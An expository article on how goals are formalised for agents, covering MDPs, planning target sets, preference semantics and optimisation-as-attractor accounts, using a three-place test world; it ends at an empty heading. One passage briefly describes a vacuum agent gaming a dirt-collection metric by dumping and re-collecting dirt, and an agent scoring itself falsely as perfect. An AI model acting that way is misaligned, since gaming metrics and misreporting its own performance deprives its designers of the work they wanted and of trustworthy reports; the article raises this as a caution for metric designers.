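# How goals are represented in formal models of agents

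## Agents, paths and what it means to have a goal

In decision theory, planning and reinforcement learning (the study of how agents learn to act from numerical rewards), a formal model of an agent mathematically describes something that makes choices and the world in which it makes them. The model must also specify what the choices are for, and this part of it is the goal. Different literatures represent the goal as a set of states to reach, a value for the state at the end, a sum of rewards along the way, a condition on the whole course of events, or a utility (a number for how good an outcome is) attached to every complete history.

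Some of these forms can express goals that others cannot. *Agent Design Space*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's AI textbook, contrasts a robot whose goal is that Sam has coffee with a doctor who has to trade off suffering, life expectancy and cost. The robot's goal can be written as one proposition that is true or false at the end, but the doctor's requires at least a ranking of outcomes, and probably numerical values for them. The same behaviour can also look purposeful under one form and pointless under another, which is easiest to see by keeping the world and the behaviour fixed and changing only the form of the goal.

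### The agent and its world

In *Intelligent Agents*, Russell and Norvig define an agent as anything we can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. Their running example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, which senses where it is and whether there is dirt there, and can move left, move right, suck or do nothing. The definition is deliberately loose, so even a pocket calculator qualifies as an agent that chooses to display "4" when someone types in 2 + 2, though they concede that viewing it this way hardly helps us understand calculators. They regard "agent" as a tool for analysis rather than a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents.

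The modeller also has some choice in where to draw the boundary between agent and environment. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment, so a robot's motors and an animal's muscles count as part of it. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's control rather than its knowledge. A person may, for example, know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still fail to solve it.

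A state is a description of the modelled world at one moment, complete enough for the model's purpose. Poole and Mackworth's thermostat is either off or heating, and its room is cold, comfortable or hot, which makes six states. The state must include the thermostat's condition because in a comfortable room the thermostat should keep doing whatever it was doing, and the room temperature alone does not show what that was.

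An action is whatever the agent can choose in a state. It can be as small as a voltage on a robot arm's motor or as large as a decision to go to graduate school.

A Markov decision process combines a set of states S, a set of actions A, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after action a in state s, and usually a reward R(s, a, s′) for that step. *Decision Processes*, another section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook, gives the example of Sam, who each weekend is either healthy or sick and either relaxes or goes to a party.

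| Sam is | Sam chooses to | Chance of being healthy next weekend | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| healthy | relax | 0.95 | 7 |
| healthy | party | 0.7 | 10 |
| sick | relax | 0.5 | 0 |
| sick | party | 0.1 | 2 |

"Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state, not on the world, so the state has to include everything about the past that affects the future. If Sam's chance of recovery fell with each week of illness, a single "sick" state would leave out relevant information, and the modeller would have to split it by week.

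A path is the sequence of states and actions from the start of a process to its end, and it is infinite if the process never stops. One of Sam's paths might begin healthy, party, sick, relax, healthy. A path is also called a trajectory or a history.

A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each situation, including situations that never arise. If Sam's choice depends only on Sam's present health, and not on chance, there are four policies: always relax, always party, relax only when healthy, and relax only when sick. All four are stationary, meaning the choice depends on the present state and not on the time or the past.

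Authors disagree about how much a policy may take into account. Sutton and Barto define it as a map from states to probabilities of actions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, lets a policy depend on the entire finite history and reserves the word "markovian" for policies that depend only on the last state. The narrow definition is sufficient if the goal is a discounted sum of rewards (a sum in which later rewards count for less), because an endless process with such a goal always has an optimal policy that is stationary. But that result concerns one way of writing goals, and the wide definition is safer for comparing several, since the narrow one would exclude some behaviours before any goal is considered.

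Rewards raise a similar problem because they are already one way of writing a goal, so including them in the model fixes in advance how goals are represented. Cifuentes instead uses a controlled Markov decision process, which consists only of the triple (S, A, P), and states goals separately as conditions on histories.

### Three places and five behaviours

The smallest useful test world has three places, A, B and C. The agent starts at A, and at each step it stays where it is or moves to either of the other two. Moves never fail, so P(s′ | s, a) is 1 if a is the action "go to s′" and 0 otherwise. A list of places is therefore enough to describe a path. Every place is one step from every other, so no early choice rules out a later one. Five behaviours in this world are enough to distinguish the main ways of writing a goal.

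| Behaviour | Path | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | A C C C … | goes straight to C and remains there |
| Detour | A B C C … | goes to C by way of B and remains there |
| Visit | A C A A A … | goes to C once, returns to A and remains there |
| Circuit | A B C A B C … | goes round all three places for ever |
| Stay | A A A … | never leaves A |

A stationary policy without randomness assigns one move to each place, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 of them. Nine produce Stay, because the agent never leaves A and its moves at B and C make no difference. Three produce Direct, and they differ only in what the agent would do at B. Detour and Circuit are each produced by one policy. A path therefore does not always reveal the whole policy. Someone who watches an agent follow Direct forever learns nothing about what it would do if placed at B.

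No stationary policy produces Visit, because the agent must leave A the first time and stay there the second, and a rule that depends only on the present place is the same on both occasions. Choosing at random does not help. If the agent at A moves to C with some probability p above zero, it has the same chance of leaving at every later step at A, so the probability that it stays there forever is zero.

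Visit requires only a little memory. The agent could keep a record of whether it has been to C, and go to C if it hasn't, or go to A and stay there if it has. It could also use a clock, with the rule "go to C on the first move and to A on every later one". Both rules give the same path in this world, but they are different policies. If the first move failed and left the agent at A, the agent with the record would try again, while the agent with the clock would stay at A without ever having reached C.

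A modeller can also move the record into the state, as Poole and Mackworth do with the thermostat's internal condition. The states are then pairs such as "at A, has been to C", and Visit is stationary over these pairs. So whether a behaviour needs memory depends on what the state contains. The three places alone satisfy the Markov property, because the current place and the action determine where the agent goes next, but they may still leave out information that a goal depends on.

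### Three meanings of "goal-directed"

Calling a behaviour goal-directed in a formal model can mean that it achieves the goal, that it is the best available behaviour for the goal, or that the goal explains it better than a rival account does. Even in ordinary cases, a behaviour can meet some of these conditions but not others.

Achievement is a relation between a path and a goal. In Cifuentes's notation, h ⊨ φ means that history h satisfies goal φ. The goal might require the agent to reach some state eventually, or to reach one state and be in another at the next step. If chance plays a part, Pr(φ | π, s) is the probability that policy π achieves φ from starting state s. Neither h ⊨ φ nor this probability indicates how hard the goal was or whether the agent could have done better.

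Cifuentes calls a policy δ-optimal for a goal if its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best chance that any policy has. Because this definition compares a policy only with its alternatives, even an optimal policy can have a low chance of success. In one of Cifuentes's examples, an agent moves along a line of five places. Each move can fail and leave the agent where it was, and a successful outward move from either end takes it back to the middle. The goal is to reach an end and be back in the middle one step later. If moves to the left succeed with probability 0.2 and moves to the right with probability 0.1, the best policy from the middle is to go left every time, and it fails four times in five.

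Russell and Norvig make the same point with a pedestrian who crosses an empty street to greet a friend and is killed by a cargo door falling from an airliner. Crossing was the rational choice, because they define rationality as maximising expected rather than actual performance. Conversely, someone who wanders through a maze for an hour before finding the exit has achieved the goal of getting out, but has done badly by any measure that penalises time.

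We can judge whether an agent has a goal by comparing how well that goal and other accounts explain its behaviour. A weak chess player may lose every game and fail to find the best moves, but the goal of winning still predicts the player's moves much better than chance does. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) quotes a definition of this type from MacDermott and colleagues, in which a decision is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that we can predict it well by assuming it optimises that function. By this definition, a mouse that keeps moving towards the cheese is much more goal-directed towards reaching it than a mouse that wanders at random.

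Behaviour can also achieve a goal without being well explained by it. *Intelligent Agents* gives the example of the sphex wasp, which drags a caterpillar to its burrow, goes in to check that all is well, then comes out and drags the caterpillar inside as food for its young. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, the wasp drags it back and checks again, and it will do this dozens of times. Left alone, the wasp achieves what looks like the goal of feeding its young, but that goal doesn't predict the repeated checking, whereas a fixed routine does.

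Rajcic and Søgaard illustrate the gap between optimality and explanation by replacing the mouse with a stone. The stone cannot move, so no available action would bring it nearer to the cheese, and its behaviour is trivially optimal. Yet few people would say that it wants the cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that MacDermott and colleagues may already have dealt with the stone, with their result that no system is goal-directed towards a utility it cannot affect. They also give a harder case, in which the cheese is replaced with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. Whether the mouse "affects" the outcome then depends on how the modeller describes it.

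Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any system with outputs can be read as if it had a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° can be read as having the goal of setting it to 20°, and a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill. A reward of zero everywhere is consistent with every behaviour, because it makes all behaviours equally good. We therefore need a further principle to decide which goals count as meaningful, and Abel and colleagues hold that the choice of principle is arbitrary.

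Their argument is philosophical, without a formal proof, and "arbitrary" seems too strong. One candidate they discuss, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is to speak of goals where doing so is useful for understanding a system. What is useful depends on what an observer wants to predict, but some choices still do better than others. Even so, a verdict on Direct or Circuit depends on the goal, on the way goals are written and on which of the three meanings is used.

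### The score and the states an agent pursues

The word "goal" is also ambiguous. It can mean the measure that scores an agent, called a success metric, or the states that the agent's policy in fact steers it towards, called target states. The rewards in Sam's table are a success metric. When next weekend's rewards count for 0.8 as much as this weekend's, the best policy is to party when healthy and relax when sick. Relaxing while sick earns 0, whereas partying would earn 2, so the policy gives up reward now to get back to health. Health is therefore a target state of this policy, though it isn't labelled as a goal anywhere in the table.

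Different metrics can lead to the same target states. Sutton and Barto describe a cart that has to keep a hinged pole upright. A designer can give a reward of +1 for every step without a fall, or −1 for each fall and 0 for every other step, with later falls counting less. Under either scheme, the cart earns the most reward by keeping the pole up for as long as possible.

A metric can also reward behavior its designer did not intend. If a vacuum cleaner is scored by the amount of dirt it picks up in a shift, the best policy is to clean the floor, dump the dirt out and pick it up again. Awarding a point for each clean square at each time step removes that incentive. Russell and Norvig advise designers to score what they want in the environment, not how they think the agent should behave. They also warn against letting an agent score its own performance, since it could then get a perfect score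 by wrongly judging that it had done perfectly.

In an agent that learns, the metric and the target can also operate at different times. Rewards shape the policy during learning, and once learning stops, the policy keeps steering towards whatever target it has learned, even if nobody computes the rewards any more. Decision theory tends to treat the two as one, because a utility function built from a person's preferences both ranks the outcomes and describes what the person wants. This causes little trouble when the preferences are given from the start, but more when we try to infer a goal from behaviour, because behaviour shows what the policy steers towards without settling which metric shaped it.

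### Why not every utility function can be a goal

Every behaviour maximises some utility function over complete histories. If, to treat all these cases fairly, we let any utility function count as a goal, then Direct, Stay, the rock and the broken thermostat would all be "goal-directed" in the optimality sense, and calling them so would give no information about any of them.

Any proposed account of goal-directedness must therefore pass a test: its goals cannot be just the set of all utility functions. They must be a narrower class of utility functions or something else, such as conditions phrased in the concepts the agent itself uses. The test rests on intuitions about what deserves to be called a goal, and no theorem requires it. An economist who uses utility only to summarise consistent choices has no particular reason to accept it.

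If "goal-directed" means optimal for some utility function, the objection is decisive, because any path is optimal for a function that gives 1 to exactly that path and 0 to all others. The objection matters less if "goal-directed" means that a utility function helps explain the behaviour. Such a function is about as long as a plain record of the path and predicts no better, so a preference for simple explanations would exclude it without any rule about which functions are admissible.

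A class of goals can also be too narrow. If it can't express the goal of going to C once and coming home, then Visit is aimless by definition, even though people run errands like this every day. For each way of writing goals, we therefore ask which of the five behaviours it can count as goal-directed, and whether it excludes any behaviour at all.

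## A set of target states in planning

Planning is the branch of AI that studies how to choose a sequence of actions before carrying them out. Classical planning represents a goal in the simplest way, as a condition that every state either meets or fails. The states that meet the condition form a subset G of the set of states S, and a plan succeeds if it takes the world into G. Pistore and Vardi call these conditions reachability goals in *The Planning Spectrum* (2011). Classical planning also assumes that the agent knows the initial state and that each action has one certain result.

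### From the General Problem Solver to PDDL

Newell and Simon's *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (1958) describes the General Problem Solver, an early program of this kind. The program finds a difference between the present situation and the goal, then looks for an operator (a model of an action) that would reduce it. If the operator can't be applied yet, making it applicable becomes a subproblem.

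In *STRIPS*, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) combined this strategy with formal logic in a planner for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. The planner represents a state as a list of statements, such as AT(B, b) for "object B is at place b", and a goal as a logical formula. The task "push a box to place b" becomes ∃u (BOX(u) ∧ AT(u, b)), which means some object u is a box and is at b. Every state with a box at b belongs to the target set, whichever box it is and whatever else is true.

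Each operator has preconditions that must hold before the planner can apply it, a delete list of statements that stop being true, and an add list of statements that become true. Any statement on neither list stays as it was. Without this convention, the designer would have to write rules for everything an action leaves unchanged, such as a rule that objects stay put when the robot walks across the room.

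In the example that Nilsson and Fikes work through, the robot is at place a, object B is at b, object C is at c, and there is a fourth place, k. The goal is AT(B, k) ∧ ¬AT(C, c), so B has to be at k and C anywhere except c. There are two operators:

- goto(x, y) requires the robot to be at x, and moves it to y.
- push(u, x, y) requires both the robot and object u to be at x, and moves both to y.

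Neither half of the goal holds at the start, and only pushing moves objects. STRIPS therefore finds two relevant operators, pushing C to some place y and pushing B to k. If STRIPS begins with C, the robot must first be at c, which goto(a, c) achieves. STRIPS can then apply the push while leaving y open. Pushing B from b to k then requires the robot to be at b. Since the robot ends up wherever it pushes C, STRIPS sets y to b.

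| Action | Stops being true | Becomes true | Robot, B and C are now at |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | a, b, c |
| goto(a, c) | robot at a | robot at c | c, b, c |
| push(C, c, b) | robot at c, C at c | robot at b, C at b | b, b, b |
| push(B, b, k) | robot at b, B at b | robot at k, B at k | k, k, b |

Three things can each be in one of four places, so this world has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 states. The target set contains 12 of them, because B must be at k, C can be in any of three places, and the robot can be in any of four.

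The Planning Domain Definition Language, PDDL, gave researchers a common notation for such problems, so that they could compare planners at a competition in 1998. The manual by Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), *PDDL*, includes a problem in which a dictionary and a briefcase are at home, with a paycheck inside the briefcase. The goal is to have the briefcase and the dictionary at the office and the paycheck at home:

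(and (at B office) (at D office) (at P home))

Moving the briefcase moves everything in it, so the obvious plan is to take the paycheck out, put the dictionary in and carry the briefcase to the office. But the formula concerns only the final state, so a plan that takes the paycheck to the office and back would also satisfy it.

PDDL uses the same kind of formula for goals and preconditions, built with "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists". A precondition must hold before a particular action, so a planner can treat it as a subgoal.

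### Reaching the set and staying in it

A plan ends when it has been carried out, but many agents keep acting. In *Lifeworld Analysis*, Agre and Horswill therefore distinguish two kinds of success. They define an environment E as a pair (S, A) of states and actions, where each action maps states to states. A control problem is a pair (E, G), where the goal G is a subset of S. A policy solves the problem if it eventually reaches a state in G. It "solves the problem and halts" if it also stays in G after entering it.

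In one of their environments, a robot in a corridor of offices can move up, move down or stay. Suppose there are five offices, numbered 0 to 4, and the robot starts at 0 with the policy of always moving up. If G is {2}, the policy solves the problem without halting, because the robot passes office 2 and ends at 4. If G is {4}, the same policy solves the problem and halts, because moving up from the last office leaves the robot where it is.

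In some worlds, an agent cannot halt when it reaches a target state. Agre and Horswill describe a "flip-flop" world with two states, 0 and 1, and a single action that switches between them. An agent with the target set {1} reaches it on every second step but has to leave on the next step.

Planning goals also differ in when they must be true. *Initial States and Goals*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook, defines an achievement goal as a proposition that must be true in the final state. A maintenance goal must be true in every state the agent passes through, and is often a safety requirement. A transient goal must be true at some point in the plan but, according to the book's first edition, need not be true at the end.

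Poole and Mackworth also list resource goals, such as using as little fuel as possible, which don't correspond to any set of states. In *Where do goals come from?*, Rolf and Asada (2014) define a goal as a set of equivalent world states that an agent desires to bring about by its own action. This definition excludes open-ended improvement, because it specifies no particular value that the agent could reach. It also excludes wishing for a sunny day, because the agent can't bring one about.

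The paths in the test world never end, so an achievement goal has to mean that the agent reaches the target and remains there. "Reach C" is a transient goal with the target set {C}, and "reach C and remain" is an achievement goal with the same set. "Never leave A" is a maintenance goal with the set {A}.

| Behaviour | Reach C | Reach C and remain | Never leave A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct (A C C C …) | yes | yes | no |
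| Detour (A B C C …) | yes | yes | no |
| Visit (A C A A …) | yes | no | no |
| Circuit (A B C A B C …) | yes | no | no |
| Stay (A A A …) | no | no | yes |

All three goals exclude at least one behaviour, so they avoid the problem with unrestricted utility functions. A badly chosen target set such as "Reach A" does not avoid it, because the agent starts at A and all five behaviours therefore satisfy the goal.

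No subset of the three places picks out Visit alone under any of these readings. One remedy is to combine a transient goal at C with an achievement goal at A, although goals that fix an order of events generally need conditions on the whole path. Another is to use the enlarged states that make Visit stationary. If the target set contains only "at A, has been to C", Visit is the only one of the five that reaches it and stays there.

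### Success when actions can fail

When the result of every action is certain, a plan either reaches the target or doesn't. Suppose instead that the move from A to C sometimes fails and leaves the agent at A, while all other moves still work. The agent could try the direct move once and stop, repeat it until it reaches C, or go by way of B.

These are examples of the three kinds of plan that Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues (2003) define in *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking*. Trying once is a weak plan, which has some chance of success. Going by way of B is a strong plan, because it reaches C whatever happens. Trying repeatedly is a strong cyclic plan. It may loop, but success always remains possible, and the plan can end only at the target.

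A strong cyclic plan depends on an assumption called fairness. In the version discussed in *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains* (2019), repeating an action in the same state eventually produces each of its possible effects. This assumption is reasonable for a robot whose grip sometimes slips, but not for one pushing at a locked door. *Temporally Extended Goal Recognition in Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Domain Models* (2023) points out that even under fairness, a strong cyclic plan can't guarantee success within a fixed number of steps.

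Planners accept these weaker guarantees because strong plans are often unavailable. In *SAP Speaks PDDL* (2014), almost 75% of a very large sample of planning tasks for business processes had no strong plan.

Pistore and Vardi prove that weak, strong and strong cyclic plans are the only grades of success for reachability goals, if we consider only which outcomes are possible and not how likely they are. They imagine two players, one hostile to the goal and one friendly, who take turns choosing the outcomes of the agent's actions. The agent needs only a weak plan if the friendly player makes every choice, but a strong one if the hostile player does. A strong cyclic plan corresponds to a game in which the hostile player chooses for a finite time and the friendly player then takes over. More complicated sequences of turns produce no further grades, because the friendly player can reach the target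 as soon as it has control, if the target is reachable at all, and the hostile player cannot undo this. For general conditions on the path, the same method gives eight grades instead of three.

If the probabilities are known, we can compare plans more finely. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, define the goal-probability function of a policy π as

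P^π(s) = Σₜ Pr(the agent first enters G at step t, starting from s and following π).

If the direct move from A to C works nine times in ten, trying it once gives a 0.9 probability of reaching C. Trying until it works raises that probability to 0.9 + 0.09 + 0.009 + … = 1. Going through B also gives a probability of 1.

MAXPROB is the problem of finding a policy with the highest probability of reaching a target state. Planners can rewrite it as a problem about rewards or costs. For example, *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) uses a cost of −1 for reaching a target state and 0 for every other step.

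The choice between trying the direct move repeatedly and going by way of B becomes important if failure is permanent. Kolobov and colleagues call a state a dead end if no policy has any chance of reaching the target from it. If a failed direct move broke the robot instead of leaving it at A, the direct route would reach the target with a probability of only 0.9, and MAXPROB would require the detour. In the original case, where the robot can try again, both routes are equally good under MAXPROB, although repeated attempts take about 1.1 steps on average and the detour takes two.

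Kolobov and colleagues use cost to break such ties. In their example of climbers on Everest, death has an infinite cost and every route carries some risk of it, so every policy has an infinite expected cost and comparing expected costs is useless. They propose finding the policies with the highest probability of reaching the summit, then choosing the one with the lowest cost. But they don't think the probability of success should always come first. Someone who remembers on the day that they have a ticket for a concert in another city could hire a business jet, which would almost certainly arrive in time, or take a much cheaper flight with a connection they might miss. Missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket, so the cheaper flight is the rational choice. Reaching that verdict requires a cost for failure as well as the target set, "at the concert".

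### Where a target set gives no guidance

The concert example shows a general weakness of target sets. They divide outcomes into successes and failures but don't distinguish between outcomes within either group.

A goal defined as a set of target states therefore has no degrees of success. After the second action in the STRIPS example, C has left c but B has not reached k. If the robot's battery ran out at that point, the result would count as a failure, just as if the robot had never moved. The designers of STRIPS planned to consider the number of remaining goals when choosing which branch of the search to explore next, but this only guides the search and doesn't make a partly completed task count as more successful than one not started.

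A target set also does not rank successful plans. The robot could first push B to k, then go back for C and push it to a. This plan takes four actions instead of three, so it would be worse if shorter plans were preferred, but both plans end in the target set.

When no plan can succeed, the target set provides no basis for choosing what to do. If C were bolted to the floor, moving B to k would seem better than doing nothing, but both would count equally as failures. The same happens when two goals conflict. If an agent in the test world has the goals "reach C" and "never leave A", no path achieves both, so joining them with "and" leaves the target set empty and all behaviours fail equally.

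In *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, Wellman and Doyle (1991) add that achieving a goal may not even be an improvement. In their example, a hungry monkey's goal is to have bananas. Some outcomes with bananas are worse than some without, because the monkey may wait a long time, get poor bananas or slip on a peel along the way. A utility function with one value for "has bananas" and a lower value for "has no bananas" could not represent these differences.

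### Goals as preferences, other things equal

Wellman and Doyle's answer is to define goals in terms of preferences. They describe each outcome by a list of attributes, which they call a framing. One attribute records whether a proposition γ holds, and the rest, β, record everything else. They call γ a goal if, for every value of β that allows the comparison,

(γ, β) ≽ (¬γ, β),

where ≽ means "is at least as good as" for the agent. In words, the agent never prefers γ to be false when other things are equal. If it sometimes strictly prefers γ to be true, γ is a strict goal. The monkey can have the goal of getting bananas without preferring every outcome with bananas to every outcome without them.

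When there are several goals, one outcome is at least as good as another if both have the same β and the first satisfies every goal that the second does. This gives some credit for partial success. For example, if C is bolted to the floor, a plan that moves B to k is better than one that leaves B at b, as long as everything outside the two goals is the same.

In the test world, where the two goals conflict, suppose the agent can follow Direct, follow Stay, or go to B and remain there (A B B B …). Direct achieves only "reach C", Stay achieves only "never leave A", and the path to B achieves neither. If both goals are strict and we describe outcomes only by which goals they meet, the agent should prefer both Direct and Stay to the path to B. This improves on the empty target set, which counts all three as failures. But the definition doesn't rank Direct against Stay, because each satisfies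 a goal that the other does not.

Even the ranking of the path to B below Direct and Stay depends on what the modeller records about each path. Direct ends at C, and the path to B ends at B. If the modeller also records where the agent ends up, other things are no longer equal, and the goals alone don't settle which of the two is better. A path that visits C and then remains at B would still rank above one that goes straight to B, because both end at B.

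Wellman and Doyle illustrate this dependence on framing with a raincoat. Someone prefers to wear it when out in the rain and not to wear it otherwise, so neither wearing it nor leaving it off is a goal under the natural framing. They then construct another framing whose attributes include "wearing a raincoat and not out in the rain" and "not wearing a raincoat and not out in the rain". When the person is not out in the rain, taking the coat off changes these attributes too, so other things are equal only in comparisons made in the rain, and wearing the coat becomes a goal. One way to avoid such results is to look for a more basic goal, such as staying dry.

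Despite these limits, Wellman and Doyle see good reasons for planners to keep using goals. A planner can check whether a state satisfies a condition without comparing it with every alternative, and adopting a goal also expresses a commitment that helps to organise the search. Under their definition, a goal partially summarises the agent's preferences. To choose between Direct and Stay, the agent would also need to know how strongly it prefers reaching C to staying at A. Later versions of PDDL moved towards representing such preferences. The International Planning Competition describes soft goals in PDDL3, which a plan may leave unmet, though doing so lowers the plan's quality.

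## Target states that a system settles into

A planner starts with a set of target states and looks for actions that reach one of them. An observer can instead watch where a system ends up and treat those states as its goal. Nobody has to write the goal down first, so the method applies to thermostats and animals as well as planners.

### Feedback, plasticity and persistence

During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. According to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purpose as action that narrows the gap between a present state and an intended one.

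Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, call behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed at a final condition, in which the behaving object reaches a definite relation in space or time to something else. A target-seeking torpedo has such a final condition, but a clock does not, even though the clockmaker built it for a purpose. The clock's movement is orderly but does not lead to any specific final condition.

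They also hold that purposeful behaviour needs negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from the goal controls what the object does. Some behaviour uses signals from the goal only at the start, such as a frog's strike at a fly, which is too fast to correct on the way. Even with continuous feedback, a machine that steers towards a moving light may overshoot, correct too strongly and swing more and more widely until it misses.

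Later philosophers, including Gerd Sommerhoff and Ernest Nagel, tried to say what such systems have in common without using words like "goal" or "purpose". Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, summarises their account in two conditions:

- A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal routes.
- It is persistent if, when a disturbance within a certain range would otherwise prevent the outcome, it makes compensating changes that keep it on course.

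One of Nagel's examples is the water content of mammals' blood, which stays near 90%. If an animal drinks or sweats, its kidneys adjust how fast they remove water from the blood, and its muscles adjust how fast they release water into it. Plasticity and persistence depend on how a system is organised now, so its designer's intentions don't determine its goal. A weapon can be organised to kill bystanders even if its designer intended something else.

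### A small target in a larger basin

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) restates the idea in terms of dynamical systems, whose state changes over time according to a fixed rule. An optimising system tends to move towards a small set of target states from any state in a larger set, its basin of attraction, even after disturbances. The definition applies to the whole system, which does not need a separate part that does the optimising. A building site with its builders and materials is one such system. If someone takes down a wall at night, the builders put it back the next day.

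Another example is a computer program that calculates the square root of 2 by starting with a guess x and repeatedly adjusting it to reduce (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites x while the program is running, the next steps start correcting the change. Some first guesses don't lead to √2, although Flint says that the first guess can be any number. A guess of −1 leads to −√2, which makes the expression equally small, and a guess of 0 stays at 0 because the slope there is zero. An observer who tried only a few positive guesses would therefore think the basin was larger than it is.

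Several systems fail the definition:

- Moving one billiard ball while the balls are in motion changes where they all come to rest, so there is no fixed target set.
- A satellite pushed off course stays in its new orbit.
- Water in a capped bottle stays inside, but the states it stays in are the same as those it started from, and a molecule placed outside would not return.
- The universe as a whole tends towards disorder, but disordered states already make up almost all the possible ones, so the target is barely smaller than the basin.

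Flint treats optimisation as a matter of degree. A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom from many positions, but a barrier can stop it. A robot built to get the ball to the bottom can lift it over the barrier, so adding the robot lets the system withstand more kinds of disturbance. The robot also adds weaknesses, since changing a single bit in its memory might disable it.

### Measuring the target in bits

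Flint's definition does not say how small the target has to be. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, offers a measure of size, although it starts from a ranking of states by preference. For a finite set of equally likely states, it is

bits = log₂(number of possible states ÷ number of states at least as good as the outcome).

Each bit of optimisation halves the share of states that are at least as good as the one reached. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), reaching the second-best of eight outcomes scores log₂(8/2) = 2 bits. Ties lower the score. Suppose we flip a coin three times and want as many heads as possible. Three heads score 3 bits, but two heads score only 1, because four of the eight possible sequences have at least two heads.

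If the states are not equally likely, the score uses probabilities instead of counts, so it depends on what we expected. Altair's *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) imagines probes landing on a planet whose surface we cannot see. The probes roll long distances and gather in clusters, which would be surprising if we expected them to stay where they landed. Once we know that the planet has craters, the clustering is no longer surprising and scores fewer bits.

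Yudkowsky measures, in bits, how unlikely a final state was, whereas Flint asks whether the system would reach that state again after a disturbance. Yudkowsky adds that we should speak of optimisation only when no better mechanical description is available, so we need not attribute a preference for heads to a coin that always lands heads.

### What the five behaviours settle into

The test world has three places, which we can treat as equally likely. To use Yudkowsky's measure when no preference is given, we can rank the places where the agent settles above the others. Settling in one place then scores log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. Ending up alternating between B and C counts as settling into a set of two places, and scores log₂(3/2) = 0.58 bits.

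| Behaviour | Policy | Settles into | If moved to another place | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | always go to C | C | returns to C | 1.58 |
| Detour | from A to B, from B to C, then stay | C | returns to C | 1.58 |
| Visit | go to C if it has not been there, otherwise to A | A | returns to A | 1.58 |
| Circuit | from A to B, from B to C, from C to A | A, B and C | continues round from there | 0 |
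| Stay | always go to A | A | returns to A | 1.58 |
| Stay | always stay put | A | remains where it is | 1.58 |

The last two rows have the same path, A A A …, and the same number of bits. But if we move the agent to B, it returns to A under "always go to A" and remains at B under "always stay put". Only the first policy has A as a target in Flint's sense, because the second never reaches A from another state. Of the nine stationary policies that produce Stay, three return to A from both B and C, two from only one, and four from neither. The path alone therefore does not show whether Stay has a goal.

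Circuit settles into a set that contains every state. No larger basin surrounds this set, so this representation gives Circuit no goal, just as Rosenblueth and colleagues found no final condition in a clock. A repeating loop can be a target in Flint's sense if the system returns to it from outside. If we added a fourth place, D, from which the agent moves to A and joins the circuit, the target set would be {A, B, C}, worth log₂(4/3) = 0.42 bits. But this goal is only to be anywhere except D, and an agent that went round in the opposite order would have the same goal.

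Visit settles at A, so its goal here is A. This is not the goal we would expect, because it omits the trip to C. As with planning goals, adding the record of past visits to the state restores the trip.

This way of reading goals excludes surprisingly few policies. Of the 27 stationary policies, 21 have at least one target set with a larger basin, because they send the agent to the same next place from two different places. The other six, such as Circuit and "always stay put", never do this. Also requiring a minimum number of bits or recovery from every place could exclude more policies.

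### The marble and the pendulum

Physical systems raise the same difficulty. A marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl from any side, and rolls back if pushed. Its behavior is plastic and persistent, but few people would say it has a goal. The same is true of a pendulum that friction brings to rest. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau calls excluding such cases the equilibrium problem, and examines several conditions that a defender of Nagel's account could add.

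| Added condition | Bedau's objection |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system. | A pendulum on a rubber band whose length varies with temperature satisfies it. |
| At least two independent forces restore the goal state. | A steel pendulum above a magnet satisfies it. |
| Those forces are also coordinated. | The kidneys and muscles fail it, because each responds only to the blood. |
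| The disturbing forces are independent of the restoring ones. | Most real goal-directed systems fail it, because they keep the two in balance. |
| The two are independent except for the balance that the system's own structure creates. | A marble in a bowl satisfies it, because shattering the bowl destroys the balance. |

Nagel illustrated the last condition with the Watt governor, a device with spinning arms that regulates the speed of a steam engine. When the governor is disconnected, any engine speed is compatible with any position of the arms, so the balance comes from how the machine is put together. But the same is true of the marble and its bowl. Bedau concludes that the mistake is trying to define goals without referring to value. These failures make it doubtful that extra complexity is what separates a kidney from a pendulum, though they do not prove that no purely descriptive condition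 could work.

Another reply is that the marble has a goal only if someone cares where it ends up. Bedau objects that undiscovered organisms have goals that nobody cares about, and that caring about a marble does not give it a goal.

A third reply is to accept that the marble is an optimiser. *Defining optimization*, a page by the research group Dovetail, counts systems that settle into attractors as optimisers and treats agents as a more interesting special class. This fits well with Flint's degrees of robustness. Nagel worried that if almost every process were goal-directed, the term would no longer distinguish anything, but a scale of robustness can still separate the marble from the robot. The reply does not solve another problem that Bedau raises, which is that if a faulty system reliably settles into the wrong state, that state counts as its goal.

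### Goals that are never reached

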